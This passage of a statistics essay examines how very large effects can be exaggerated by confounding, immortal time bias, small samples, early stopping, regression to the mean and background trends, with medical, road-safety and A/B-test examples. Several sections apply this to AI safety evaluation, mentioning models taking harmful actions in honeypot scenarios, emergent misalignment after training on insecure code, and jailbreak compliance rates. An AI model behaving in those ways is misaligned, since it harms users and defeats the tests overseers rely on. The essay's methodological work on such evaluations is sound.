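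It is harder to judge how much frailty exaggerated the benefit against COVID-19. If frailty distorted admissions as much as deaths, the true effectiveness would be about 42%, not 75%. But when Lyth and colleagues simulated a population with less frailty and fairer access to vaccination, effectiveness fell only to 69%. For a 12.5-fold effect like the one Costa considered, even a 3.7-fold distortion would leave a real reduction of more than threefold. Frailty of this kind could therefore make a very large effect look much larger than it is, without accounting for all of it.

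### Criticisms of the E-value

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum object in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (2019) that the E-value adds no information to the effect estimate. The formula supports this, because the E-value, RR + √(RR(RR − 1)), depends only on the risk ratio (RR). For large ratios it is about 2RR − ½, so an E-value of 39.5 is another way of reporting a twentyfold effect. They also argue that no general cut-off can separate safe E-values from unsafe ones, because the likely confounders differ between subjects.

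Critics disagree about how E-values mislead. Ioannidis and his co-authors worry that they give false reassurance, since dozens of modest confounders might add up to a strong one. Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist, thinks they can cause needless alarm, because researchers may already have removed much of the hidden confounding by adjusting for related factors such as age and sex. In 2022, Sjölander and Greenland showed how both could be right in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether people who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis later. They assumed that the 14 background factors in the records were the only confounders, then hid them and calculated how far the result moved.

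With all 14 factors hidden, the risk ratio was 1.24, compared with 1.15 when the analysis took them into account, a bias of only 7%. Yet the hidden factors had very strong links, with a at 9.93 and b at 261. When there are many factors, a and b are set by the most extreme combinations of age, illness, cancer type and so on, however few patients have them. These values give a bounding factor of about 9.6, so the bound could not rule out a nearly tenfold distortion.

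This also weakens the argument for very large effects. A single gene or habit is unlikely to have two links of strength 19.5, but a collection of ordinary differences between patients could more plausibly have them, and the bound applies to the whole collection. If the links exceed the E-value, the bound can no longer rule out that confounding produced the effect, though the Swedish example shows that this doesn't prove it did.

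Defenders of the E-value accept part of this. Ding and VanderWeele said in 2015 that their inequality needs no assumptions about the confounder, but that choosing plausible values for a and b is an assumption. The later dispute was largely about practice. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) reviewed published uses and found that few papers that gave E-values concluded that confounding threatened their results. The E-values in those few papers overlapped in size with the E-values in the rest. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, replied that misuse was a reason for reporting guidelines. They pointed out that 52 of the 69 comparison papers in the same review, which gave no E-values, didn't discuss unmeasured confounding. That is a fair argument for making researchers consider the problem, but it doesn't make a high E-value reassuring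 on its own.

### When something else changed at the same time

The high E-value of a very large effect is least helpful when every treated unit also received some other change and no untreated unit did. Then q₀ is zero, a is unlimited and B equals b. If the other change would cut the outcome tenfold on its own, it can explain an observed tenfold reduction, even though the E-value is 19.5. It could still explain that reduction if 1% of the treated units missed it, but it would need an elevenfold effect. Smaller changes can also combine, so a fourfold and a fivefold reduction that act independently would together explain a twentyfold one.

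Comparing two successive versions of an AI model has this weakness. Suppose version 1 takes the harmful action in 20% of honeypot scenarios and version 2 in 1%, and the company credits new safety training. Version 2 may also have a larger underlying network, newer training data and different standing instructions. Any such change would be present in every test of version 2 and absent from every test of version 1. If one of them makes version 2 ask for permission before it uses any tool, for instance, the rate of harmful actions might fall twentyfold even if the safety training had no effect. Running more scenarios would make both rates more precise, but the comparison would still include only two models.

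Cornfield and his co-authors could also argue that few factors multiply the risk of cancer by nine. An AI company would have a harder time making a similar argument, because if it believes that one change to a model's training can cut the misalignment rate twentyfold, it can't easily rule out that another change could too.

A control run solves this problem if it differs from version 2 only in lacking the safety training. Both models then include every companion change, so a is 1 and the bounding factor is b/b, which equals 1 however strong those changes are.

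### Selection and immortal time

Ding and VanderWeele state that their method deals only with unmeasured confounding, not with measurement error or selection bias, which arises from how people enter a study or stay in it. The statistician Joseph Berkson had raised a selection argument about the follow-up studies of smokers, suggesting that they might have started with groups whose health already differed in a way that wasn't true of the general population. Cornfield and his co-authors had to answer this separately. They replied that such a difference should fade over the years, whereas the gap in lung cancer deaths grew. In the Swedish vaccine study, the gap in all-cause deaths did fade. Vaccinated people died at 0.34 times the rate of unvaccinated people in the first 90 days and 0.60 times the rate afterwards, which fits the idea that very frail people had missed vaccination.

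Errors in classifying follow-up time can be just as serious. The best-known case is research on metformin, a common diabetes drug. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a 2005 Scottish study that found 23% fewer cancers among diabetic patients who took the drug. Several other studies seemed to support this, and a pooled analysis put the reduction in cancer cases or deaths at 31%. Together with laboratory results, these findings led researchers to start randomised trials of metformin against cancer.

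Many of the studies suffered from immortal time bias. This occurs when the way researchers define the treated group means its members could not have had the outcome during some period, and the researchers count that period as time on treatment. For example, a study might follow 2,000 diabetic patients for ten years to test a drug that has no effect on cancer. Half of them will never take the drug, and the other half will start it after eight years unless they have already developed cancer. In each half, ten people a year develop cancer.

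Suppose the researchers call anyone who ever took the drug a user and count everyone's cancers from the start of the study. In the half due to take the drug, 80 people develop cancer in the first eight years and never start treatment, so they count as non-users. The other 920 become users, and 20 of them develop cancer in the last two years, a rate of 2.2%. The non-users now number 1,080 and have 180 cancers, a rate of 16.7%. The useless drug appears to cut the risk of cancer more than sevenfold, with an E-value of about 15. The difference comes from how the researchers classified people, not from the patients' health or habits. If they had counted each person's years before the first prescription as untreated, both groups would have had about one cancer per 100 people per year.

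The published effects of metformin were smaller but still striking. *Metformin and cancer in type 2 diabetes* (Farmer, Ford and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 46 studies, 21 of which looked at all cancers together. Those 21 reported relative risks from 0.23 to 1.22, and 12 of them found a statistically significant protective effect. The lowest figure is a reduction of just over fourfold, with an E-value of about 8.2. That is slightly short of very large, but GRADE reviewers could consider it for an upgrade if they overlooked the study's faults.

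Farmer and colleagues found faults in most of the research. Eight of the 24 cohort studies, which follow groups of patients over time, used a single summary of each patient's treatment over the whole follow-up, a design that easily produces immortal time bias. Of the 12 studies with significant protective results, 11 had at least a medium risk of bias in two or more respects. *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin* describes an earlier review of 24 influential studies, which found immortal time bias in 13. Nine had a related error, in which the people compared had different lengths of time to receive the drug. Three compared first-line with second-line treatments without allowing for how long patients had been ill. At least one study had more than one of these faults. All of the faults favoured metformin, and they were large enough to account for the reported benefits.

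Only three of the 46 studies that Farmer and colleagues reviewed had a low risk of bias throughout. Two found no effect. The third found a moderate reduction among long-term users but concluded that the pattern of risk didn't fit a real effect of the drug. Two pooled analyses of randomised trials in diabetic patients also found no protection against cancer.

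## Chance, selection and the record of repeated tests

Randomised trials are usually the best check on a doubtful finding, but a small trial can show a very large effect by chance. People pay most attention to results that pass a threshold, usually p < 0.05, and a small study can pass it only with a large estimate. Overestimates therefore get more attention than the underestimates that would otherwise offset them, a bias known as the winner's curse. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, point out that trials that overestimate the benefit by chance are the most likely to reach the threshold.

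### A 55% lift from rounded buttons

In 2023, the marketing researchers Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised the click rate by 55%. Their evidence was an A/B test, an online experiment that randomly assigns visitors to different versions of a page. Visitors clicked in 32 of 445 visits with square corners (7.19%) and in 53 of 474 visits with rounded corners (11.18%), which gives p = 0.037. The ratio of the two rates is only 1.55, far short of fivefold, but it is enormous for this kind of change. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), several of whom have reviewed thousands of A/B tests at large companies, say the effect is usually under 1% and rarely more than 2% or 3%.

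With so few visits, only a lift of about half could have been significant. If the corners make no difference, the standard error of the gap between the two click rates is

SE = √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of visits and p is the click rate in both groups combined. Here p is 85/919, or 9.25%, so the standard error is 1.91 percentage points. To be significant, the gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is 3.75 points, or 52% of the control rate. In whole clicks, 51 on the rounded buttons would have meant a 50% lift and p = 0.059, while 52 would have meant a 53% lift and p = 0.047. The study recorded 53. Kohavi and colleagues add that a standard correction for small counts raises the published p-value to 0.049. With that correction, 53 clicks is the lowest number that passes.

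Suppose rounding really does raise clicks by 2%. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that a study of this size would then have a 3% chance of finding a significant increase, and that any such finding would overstate the effect, by a factor of about 28 on average. That would turn a lift of 2% into one of 56%, almost exactly the published figure. The 95% confidence interval, from 3% to 147%, should have been a warning.

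To plan an A/B test, experimenters often use the formula n ≈ 16σ²/δ², where n is the number of users in each group, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference they want an 80% chance of detecting. Detecting a 2% relative lift on a control rate of 7.19% requires more than 516,000 users per group. By the same formula, a test with about 460 visits per group has an 80% chance of detecting a relative lift of roughly two thirds.

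Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the website of the SeaWorld theme park in Orlando and on two Norwegian shopping sites, fixing the length of each test in advance.

| Site | Users | Click rate, square | Click rate, rounded | Lift | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million | 47.13% | 47.21% | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG | 2.3 million | 5.43% | 5.45% | 0.29% | 0.60 |
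| Obs | 2.0 million | 10.07% | 10.14% | 0.73% | 0.09 |

Together the three tests give a lift of 0.21% (p = 0.08). They weren't exact repeats, because the original website no longer exists. The original test measured clicks on a "Contact Us" button, whereas the Norwegian tests measured clicks on "add to cart". So rounding might have helped a little on the original site, but the 2023 paper made a general claim about rounded shapes, and that claim now looks exaggerated by a factor of about a hundred or more.

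Low power (a small chance of detecting a real effect) also makes it more likely that a significant result reflects no real effect. Kohavi and colleagues report that about 10% of ideas succeed at companies running many A/B tests. Out of 1,000 ideas, roughly 100 work and 900 don't. Tests with 80% power detect 80 of the 100 that work. They also show a significant increase for 2.5% of the 900 that don't, or about 22, so around 22% of the apparent successes are false. With 3% power, the tests detect only three of the ideas that work but produce just as many false successes, so about 88% of the apparent successes are false.

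### How very large effects fare in later trials

Fivefold effects can arise in medicine in the same way when few patients have the outcome. If 14 of the 100 patients in a trial with two equal groups have the outcome, a split of 10 against 4 between the groups is not significant (p = 0.08). The smallest significant split is 11 against 3, a 3.7-fold difference, and the next, 12 against 2, is sixfold. Any significant result from such a trial is therefore large, whatever the true effect.

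Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, measured how common very large effects were in 85,002 treatment comparisons from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of reviews that pool trials on the same question. They counted an effect as very large, whether it was a harm or a benefit, if its odds ratio was 5 or more and p was below 0.05. About one comparison in six had at least one trial with a very large effect. They then drew random samples of these comparisons to see how the effects compared with the pooled results of all trials.

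| | Very large effect in the first trial | Very large effect only in a later trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all comparisons | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| Median number of events in the trial | 18 | 15 |
| Median odds ratio in the trial | 11.88 | 10.02 |
| Median odds ratio after pooling | 4.20 | 2.60 |
| Effects that became smaller after pooling | 90% | 98% |

The pooled results include the very large effect, so excluding that effect from the comparison would probably have shown more shrinkage. Effects that first appeared in later trials shrank more, perhaps because each was the most extreme of several results on the same question.

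The effect stayed very large after pooling, with p below 0.001, in 46 of 500 sampled topics (9.2%). None of the 46 concerned deaths. In the whole database, Pereira and colleagues found only one treatment with a very large, well-supported benefit for survival. It was extracorporeal oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for newborns with severe respiratory failure. Trials with very large effects were also about three times as likely as others to concern laboratory measurements. This record is discouraging for safety interventions, which mostly aim to prevent death or serious injury, but it covers only treatments that researchers chose to test in trials. In Williams's *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions frequently wrong*, Ioannidis conceded that some treatments with very large effects, such as resuscitating someone who has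 collapsed in the street, are never tested in trials.

Williams also wrote that in more than 90% of cases the very large effect "disappeared" when researchers added more studies. That is true only in the sense that the effect no longer counted as very large. A median odds ratio of 4.20 is still a strong effect, and Ioannidis told KQED, an American public broadcaster, that the effects had not necessarily gone away completely but had become much smaller. An intervention may still be well worth adopting if its effect shrinks from a twentyfold reduction to a fourfold one.

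Most statistically significant effects seem to get smaller with further testing rather than disappear. Tam, Tang and colleagues (2014), in *How Often Does an Individual Trial Agree with Its Corresponding Meta-Analysis?*, examined 647 meta-analyses. The first trial was significant in 233 of them. Among those 233, the pooled effect was in the same direction as the first trial in 99% and was also significant in 84%. Larger effects were no more reliable. The pooled result agreed with 82% of first trials that had an odds ratio above 3 or below a third, and with 86% of those that had smaller effects. Tam and colleagues conclude that doctors could cautiously act on a significant first trial in urgent cases where no other treatment exists, and so start using an effective treatment five to eight years sooner.

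That conclusion is somewhat generous, because the pooled analyses include the first trial and had a median of only five trials, so the first trial's result is partly being compared with itself. Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues (2016), in *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, used a stricter test. They looked for trials with a significant risk ratio of 5 or more, or 0.2 or less, that were followed by a separate large trial (at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without). Only 44 of the 85,002 comparisons qualified. The large trial found a smaller effect in 43 of the 44, and in 19 (43%) it found no significant effect in the same direction.

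The original trial's p-value was a good guide to which effects would be confirmed. When it was below 0.001, the large trial confirmed the effect in 19 of 21 cases. By subtraction, only 6 of the 23 effects with higher p-values were confirmed. All 44 effects were very large, so a reader could not have used size to judge which to believe. This supports Glasziou and colleagues' decision to require a p-value below 0.01 as well as a large ratio, although 21 trials are too few to set a threshold.

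Nagendran and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea that a very large effect in one trial makes further trials unnecessary, calling such a rule "neither practical nor useful". Their practical objection is strong because so few comparisons qualified. The 43% failure rate is harder to generalise. Researchers are more likely to pay for a large trial when they doubt the first one, so the sample probably contains too many weak findings. Only 9 of the 44 original trials had a low risk of bias, so flaws in how they were run, rather than chance, may explain some of the failures.

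Small trials also overstated benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic, but by less. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID-19 Treatment Outcomes* compared small and large trials of the same treatments. A lower odds ratio meant more apparent benefit, and the odds ratios in the small trials were on average 0.85 times those in the large ones. For small trials published before the first large trial, the figure was 0.81.

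### Trials that stop at a high point

Researchers often check a trial's results partway through, and they may stop it early if the treatment seems to be working, so that patients in the control group can have it too. Briel, Lane and colleagues (2009), in *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, explain that this tends to happen when the estimate is at a "random high". Later trials then show smaller effects, an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be less extreme when measured again.

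*Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori et al., 2005) reviewed 143 such trials. Half of them were stopped after 66 or fewer outcome events, and the median risk ratio was 0.53. Trials with fewer events reported larger effects.

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 trials of the same 63 questions that had not. The risk ratios in the stopped trials were on average 0.71 times those in the others (interval 0.65 to 0.77). An exaggeration of that size would make a true risk ratio of 0.8 look like 0.57, so the treatment's benefit would appear more than twice as large as it is. It would also make a 3.6-fold reduction look fivefold. The gap was widest for stopped trials with fewer than 500 events. Once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number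 of events, having a formal stopping rule made no difference to the gap.

For 39 of the 63 questions (62%), the pooled results of trials that were not stopped early showed no significant benefit. This may be too pessimistic, because excluding every trial that stopped early for benefit also excludes some evidence of real benefit. When Bassler and colleagues included the stopped trials, the average ratio rose from 0.71 to 0.85 and the share of questions without a significant benefit fell to 25%. But this second comparison includes the stopped trials' exaggerated results, so the true figures probably lie between the two sets of estimates.

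A simulation avoids this problem because its designers know the true effect. Liu and Garrison simulated a million trials, of which about 47,000 crossed the threshold for stopping halfway. In those trials, the true reduction in risk was typically about two thirds of the observed reduction, and the treatment was actually harmful in fewer than 1% of them. Liu and Garrison found that a trial needed about 250 events to keep the typical overestimate below five percentage points. These results depend on how well they expected drugs to work, and the typical overestimate rose from 15 percentage points to 24 when they assumed fewer effective drugs. They say that interventions with much larger expected benefits, such as vaccines, would need their own simulation.

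AI developers who keep adjusting their training and retesting until the misalignment rate drops below a target will also tend to stop on a lucky result.

### One trained model is one observation

The number of test prompts is a poor measure of the evidence for a training method. Suppose a company gives new safety training to one model but not to a control model, then tests each on 10,000 honeypot scenarios. It will know the two models' misalignment rates very precisely, but it will have tried the training method only once. Similarly, a doctor who gave a drug to one patient and measured that patient's blood pressure 10,000 times would still know little about how the drug affects other people.

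The outcome of training depends partly on random choices, such as a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Developers set these choices with a number called a seed. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore treats a training run from one seed as the unit of replication, meaning that each new observation requires a new run. It counts versions of a model saved during the same run as repeated measurements of that run.

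A formula shows how much difference this makes. Let m be the number of training runs, n the number of independent scenarios put to each resulting model, p the average misalignment rate and s the standard deviation of the true rate between runs. The standard error of the estimated average rate is then

SE = √[s²/m + p(1 − p)/(mn)]

Adding scenarios shrinks only the second term. If p is 10% and s is 4 percentage points, one run with 10,000 scenarios has a standard error of 4.0 points. A company that ignored variation between runs would report 0.3 points. With five runs of 1,000 scenarios each, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, even though the total number of scenarios is halved.

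Training is expensive, so many researchers don't repeat it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), most results come from a single model because training another costs much more than running more tests. The paper on the safety-training method *ThinkSafe* (2026) has no error bars across training runs, also because of the cost. For another such method, *SHARD* (2026), the researchers couldn't afford to retrain every model from several seeds, so they had two trained models answer 50 prompts five times each. The scores hardly changed, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't replace retraining the models.

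Recent studies that repeated the training found that the seed matters. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary question-and-answer data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then tested whether the models would comply with 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Part of that gap comes from selecting the widest of many comparisons, and part from randomness in the models' answers. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, though the size of the effect varied with the seed.

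In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), whether an effect was significant sometimes depended on the random seed. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with two seeds each. Another AI model scored 720 answers from each trained model for alignment, on a scale from 0 to 10. Two of the 12 showed significant emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three showed it with only one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure versions was a non-significant 0.99 points with one seed and a highly significant 2.06 points with the other. The two gaps may not differ reliably from each other, but a team using only one seed could have published either conclusion.

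Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tried to separate the sources of variation. They gave 150 small models the same safety training and measured how often each failed against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round that training. The choice of data for the original training accounted for about half of the variance between models, the particular run of that training for about a third, and the order of examples in the later training for about a fifth. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that chance in training can matter about as much as the choice of data.

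None of this shows that chance often produces fivefold differences. The rates in the study by Fraser and colleagues differed by a factor of only 1.12, although a rate near 80% cannot rise much and may not indicate how much rates near 1% vary. Rates would have to vary considerably between runs to produce a very large difference by chance. If they followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two, two runs of the same procedure would differ at least fivefold about one time in ten, and half of those differences would favour the new training. A chance difference of that size in favour of the new training would be more likely if a company trained several models and reported only the best.

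The choice of test questions can also exaggerate an effect. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the original study of emergent misalignment, by Betley and colleagues, featured eight questions chosen because they had produced interesting behaviour. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

If the company plans to release the same model it tested, a single training run is enough, and testing that model in many scenarios will help show how it behaves. The company needs more runs if it wants to credit the training method or use it again on the next model.

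### When a test finds no failures

An intervention sometimes leaves no failures at all, which makes the risk ratio zero and the reduction apparently infinite. But a low failure rate can easily produce no failures in a short test. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent scenarios all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

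p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is called the rule of three. After no failures in n attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or about 3% when n is 100. The table shows the smallest reduction compatible with a test with no failures, if the baseline rate is known exactly.

| Scenarios without a failure | Upper limit for the true rate | Smallest reduction from a 20% baseline | Smallest reduction from a 5% baseline |
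| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.1-fold | none |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20-fold | 5-fold |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 67-fold | 17-fold |

The rule also applies when the baseline is zero. If Glasziou and colleagues had used the upper limit of three spontaneous cures instead of half a cure, their ratio would have been 240 rather than 1440 for the bead, and about 13 rather than 80 for the birthmark. Both ratios would still exceed ten, but the birthmark's would do so only narrowly.

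The scenarios must also be independent. A thousand answers to ten scenarios aren't a thousand separate tests, because a model that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again.

The same caution applies to training runs, but there are so few of them that the exact formula is better than 3/n. Suppose a company counts a run as a failure if the resulting model has an unacceptable misalignment rate. After one successful run, the method's failure rate could still be as high as 95%. That upper limit falls to 63% after three successes in a row, 45% after five, and below 10% only after 29.

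Far fewer runs can show that the training has some effect, if the company also repeats the control. If the training did nothing, every ordering of the runs by misalignment rate would be equally likely. With three treated runs and three control runs, the treated runs would have the three lowest rates by chance 1 time in 20. With four of each the chance is 1 in 70, and with five of each it is 1 in 252, which is below the 0.01 that Glasziou and colleagues require.

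## Before-and-after comparisons in hospital and road safety

Hospitals and road authorities rarely have a control group, so they usually compare the rate of harm after a change with the rate before it. The comparison misleads if the rate would have fallen anyway, as can happen when managers act after an unusually bad year or when the rate is already falling.

### Regression to the mean

A region might have 1,000 equally dangerous junctions, each averaging one serious crash every two years. If crashes happen at random, about 14 junctions will have three or more in a given year, for a total of about 45 crashes. Suppose the road authority then installs cameras at all 14. Even if the cameras do nothing, crashes at those junctions should fall more than sixfold the next year, to about seven, because each junction still averages half a crash a year.

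*Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* (2020) points out that authorities usually put cameras at junctions with very high rates of crashes or violations. An AI developer who selects test scenarios in a similar way can mistake a chance drop for the effect of retraining. Suppose a model takes a harmful action on 20% of attempts in every scenario. If the developer retests only the scenarios in which the model took that action on the first attempt, the rate will drop from 100% to about 20% without any retraining.

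Real junctions are not equally dangerous, so part of a bad record is permanent. Let μ be the average number of crashes per junction in a year, v the variance of the junctions' true rates (a measure of how much they differ), and x the number of crashes at one junction this year. A simple estimate for that junction next year, without treatment, is

expected crashes = μ + [v/(v + μ)] × (x − μ)

The fraction v/(v + μ) is the share of the variation in yearly counts that comes from lasting differences between junctions. In the example above, v is zero, so every junction should return to the average of 0.5. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 0.5, v would be 0.25 and the fraction would be one third. A junction with three crashes would then have about 1.3 the next year on average, a fall of more than half. Road safety researchers use such estimates, called empirical Bayes estimates, as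 the baseline instead of the raw count.

Choosing sites on a longer record also helps. Suppose the authority had used five years of data and treated the junctions with seven or more crashes. About 14 junctions would again qualify, with 105 crashes in total, and they would be expected to have about 35 in the next five years even if the treatment did nothing. The false effect would shrink from sixfold to threefold. *Analysis of historical road accident data supporting autonomous vehicle control strategies* (2021) recommends checking whether a site still has many crashes in the following period, to tell lasting blackspots from sites that were unlucky.

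Regression to the mean is less of a problem when sites were not chosen for their bad safety records. *Does changing to brighter road lighting improve road safety* (2020) studied a British city that replaced a large share of its street lamps, with no sign that it had targeted places with many crashes. Areas with more new lamps had higher collision rates. Regression to the mean could not explain this result, because it would have made the lamps look beneficial.

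### Background trends

Suppose a hospital's infection rate falls by 30% a year for reasons unrelated to a new safety programme. Over six years, the rate per 1,000 patients is 10.0, 7.0, 4.9, 3.4, 2.4 and 1.7. If the programme begins at the start of the fourth year, comparing the first and last years shows a sixfold reduction. Comparing the years just before and just after the start shows only a 1.4-fold reduction, from 4.9 to 3.4.

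A rate that falls by a fraction r each year is multiplied by (1 − r)^t after t years. At 30% a year, a fivefold fall takes about four and a half years, and at 10% a year it takes about fifteen. An ordinary trend therefore can't produce a very large effect quickly, but it can if the two measurements are far enough apart.

Safety programmes are particularly likely to coincide with such trends. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this a "rising tide". Public concern about a problem prompts researchers to test a programme and also prompts other hospitals to make changes of their own. One of their examples is MERIT, a randomised trial of emergency teams for hospital patients whose condition was worsening. In an earlier study, the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unplanned intensive care admissions and unexpected deaths was 26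 per 1,000 admissions. In the trial's baseline period, before any of its hospitals had introduced the teams, the rate was 6.6 in one group and 7.1 in the other.

A hospital that introduced a team and compared its results with the earlier estimate could have credited the team with a nearly fourfold improvement. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the two studies rather than a real fall. In the trial, rates improved in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

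Evidence from roads suggests that confounding has seriously distorted published results. In *Evaluations of road accident blackspot treatment* (1997), the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik found that the more confounding factors an evaluation controlled for, the smaller the benefit it reported. These factors included regression to the mean, general trends in crashes, changes in traffic and the movement of crashes to nearby roads.

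A smaller estimate can be less accurate, though. The red light camera review notes that warning signs and publicity can change how people drive at junctions without cameras. If researchers use those junctions as controls, they will underestimate the cameras' effect.

### The argument over evidence in patient safety

In 2002, the medical journal *JAMA* published an exchange about how much such problems should hold up a safety programme. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) had published *Making Health Care Safer*, a review of 79 patient safety practices, in 2001. Leape (2021), in *Making Healthcare Safe*, recalls that the result was "a shocker". Few practices had good evidence behind them, and most of the highest-rated ones were rarely used or fairly obscure.

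Leape, Berwick and Bates (2002), in *What Practices Will Most Improve Safety*, called the review groundbreaking but objected to its standard of evidence. They worried that hospitals would abandon sensible practices, such as washing hands or marking the surgical site, because nobody had tested them in a trial. Their best argument is that researchers test what interests them, so a practice without a trial may be one that nobody chose to study rather than one that doesn't work.

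Some industries became safe without randomised trials. Aviation relies on detailed studies of individual accidents and on engineering research. Anaesthesia followed a similar path, and serious harm from it is now too rare to be used as a measure of the quality of care, even in large studies.

Some errors are so rare that a trial would be impossible in practice. If surgeons operate on the wrong part of the body once in 100,000 operations, a trial would need roughly five million operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an intervention had halved that rate.

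In their reply, *Safe but Sound* (Shojania, Duncan and colleagues, 2002), the review's editors accepted that some practices are common sense but stressed that others use money and staff time that hospitals could put to better use. The review's first chapter, *An Introduction to the Compendium*, gives examples of how intuition can go wrong. Many hospitals discourage doctors from giving spoken drug orders because they believe these cause mistakes, but the one thorough study the reviewers found recorded fewer errors with spoken orders than with written ones. Even marking the site of an operation can cause confusion, because some surgeons mark the place to cut and others mark the place to avoid. Doctors were also once sure that drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats helped patients, until good studies showed otherwise.

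Anaesthesia also supports this side. Another chapter, *Drawing on Safety Practices from Outside Healthcare*, accepts that anaesthesia became dramatically safer but says it is hard to find evidence that any particular practice was responsible, even for the most plausible candidates. A hospital that wants to copy the success elsewhere needs to know which change worked, even if patients having an operation may not care.

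The two sides were closer than this suggests. The reviewers said that nobody needs a large trial before removing concentrated potassium chloride from hospital wards. The drug can kill if a nurse injects it by mistake. *Trends in adverse events over time* (Shojania and Thomas, 2013) describes the dispute as largely about priorities, with one side favouring proven measures against specific complications and the other favouring broader changes such as teamwork training and information technology.

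The harder cases are programmes that seem sensible, cost a lot and depend on many people changing their habits. Here Shojania and his co-authors have the better argument, because a programme can fail even if every practice it recommends is sound.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

The best-known programme of this kind aimed to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, which are catheters placed in large veins. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) followed intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, as they adopted five practices, including cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine and removing unnecessary catheters. The programme also tried to change how staff worked together. Across 103 units, the mean rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient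 with a catheter for one day).

That is a 5.5-fold reduction in the mean, but the median unit started at only 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, so a minority of units with very high rates must have pulled up the mean. The study's statistical model estimated the eventual reduction at 66%, or about threefold. It estimated a 38% reduction in the first three months after the programme began and further falls over the next fifteen months, a gradual decline that a background trend could also produce.

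Shojania and Thomas call the study a landmark but point out that it had no control group and lost about 40% of the data it could have collected. Its count of infections also depended on how often doctors ordered blood tests. Regression to the mean is less likely to explain the result, because the programme recruited units across a state rather than only those with a bad recent record.

England then ran its own version, Matching Michigan, from 2009 to 2011. More than 200 units joined in four groups at different times, so those still waiting could serve as controls. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, report that the final infection rate in adult units was 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as in Michigan. But infections fell just as fast in units that had not yet joined, and among patients who had caught them outside intensive care, where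 the programme wasn't operating. The trial report, *'Matching Michigan'*, concluded that the reduction was probably part of a wider improvement across the health system.

A later surveillance study, *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* (2025), puts the English reduction at 60%, close to the 66% in Michigan. The English programme made no clear contribution to that reduction. But if England had introduced the programme everywhere on the same day, the reduction would have looked like evidence that it had worked there too.

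The Michigan programme may still have had an effect. English hospitals had been under government pressure to reduce infections since the mid-2000s, and the recommended catheter practices had been national policy since 2007, whereas the checklist was new to the Michigan units. Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing English units. Of the 17 participating units they visited, one transformed its practices, five stepped up existing efforts and 11 changed little. The English result therefore shows how little the programme added where hospitals were already making similar changes, not what it would do where the practices were new.

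Controlled studies of the American programme are more encouraging. In a randomised trial outside Michigan, participating hospitals reduced infections faster than the background trend. In another study, deaths in hospital fell more in 95 Michigan hospitals than in 364 hospitals in the surrounding region, though the difference in deaths within 30 days was not significant. The Michigan programme probably prevented infections, but the fivefold fall does not show how many it prevented.

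### The surgical checklist

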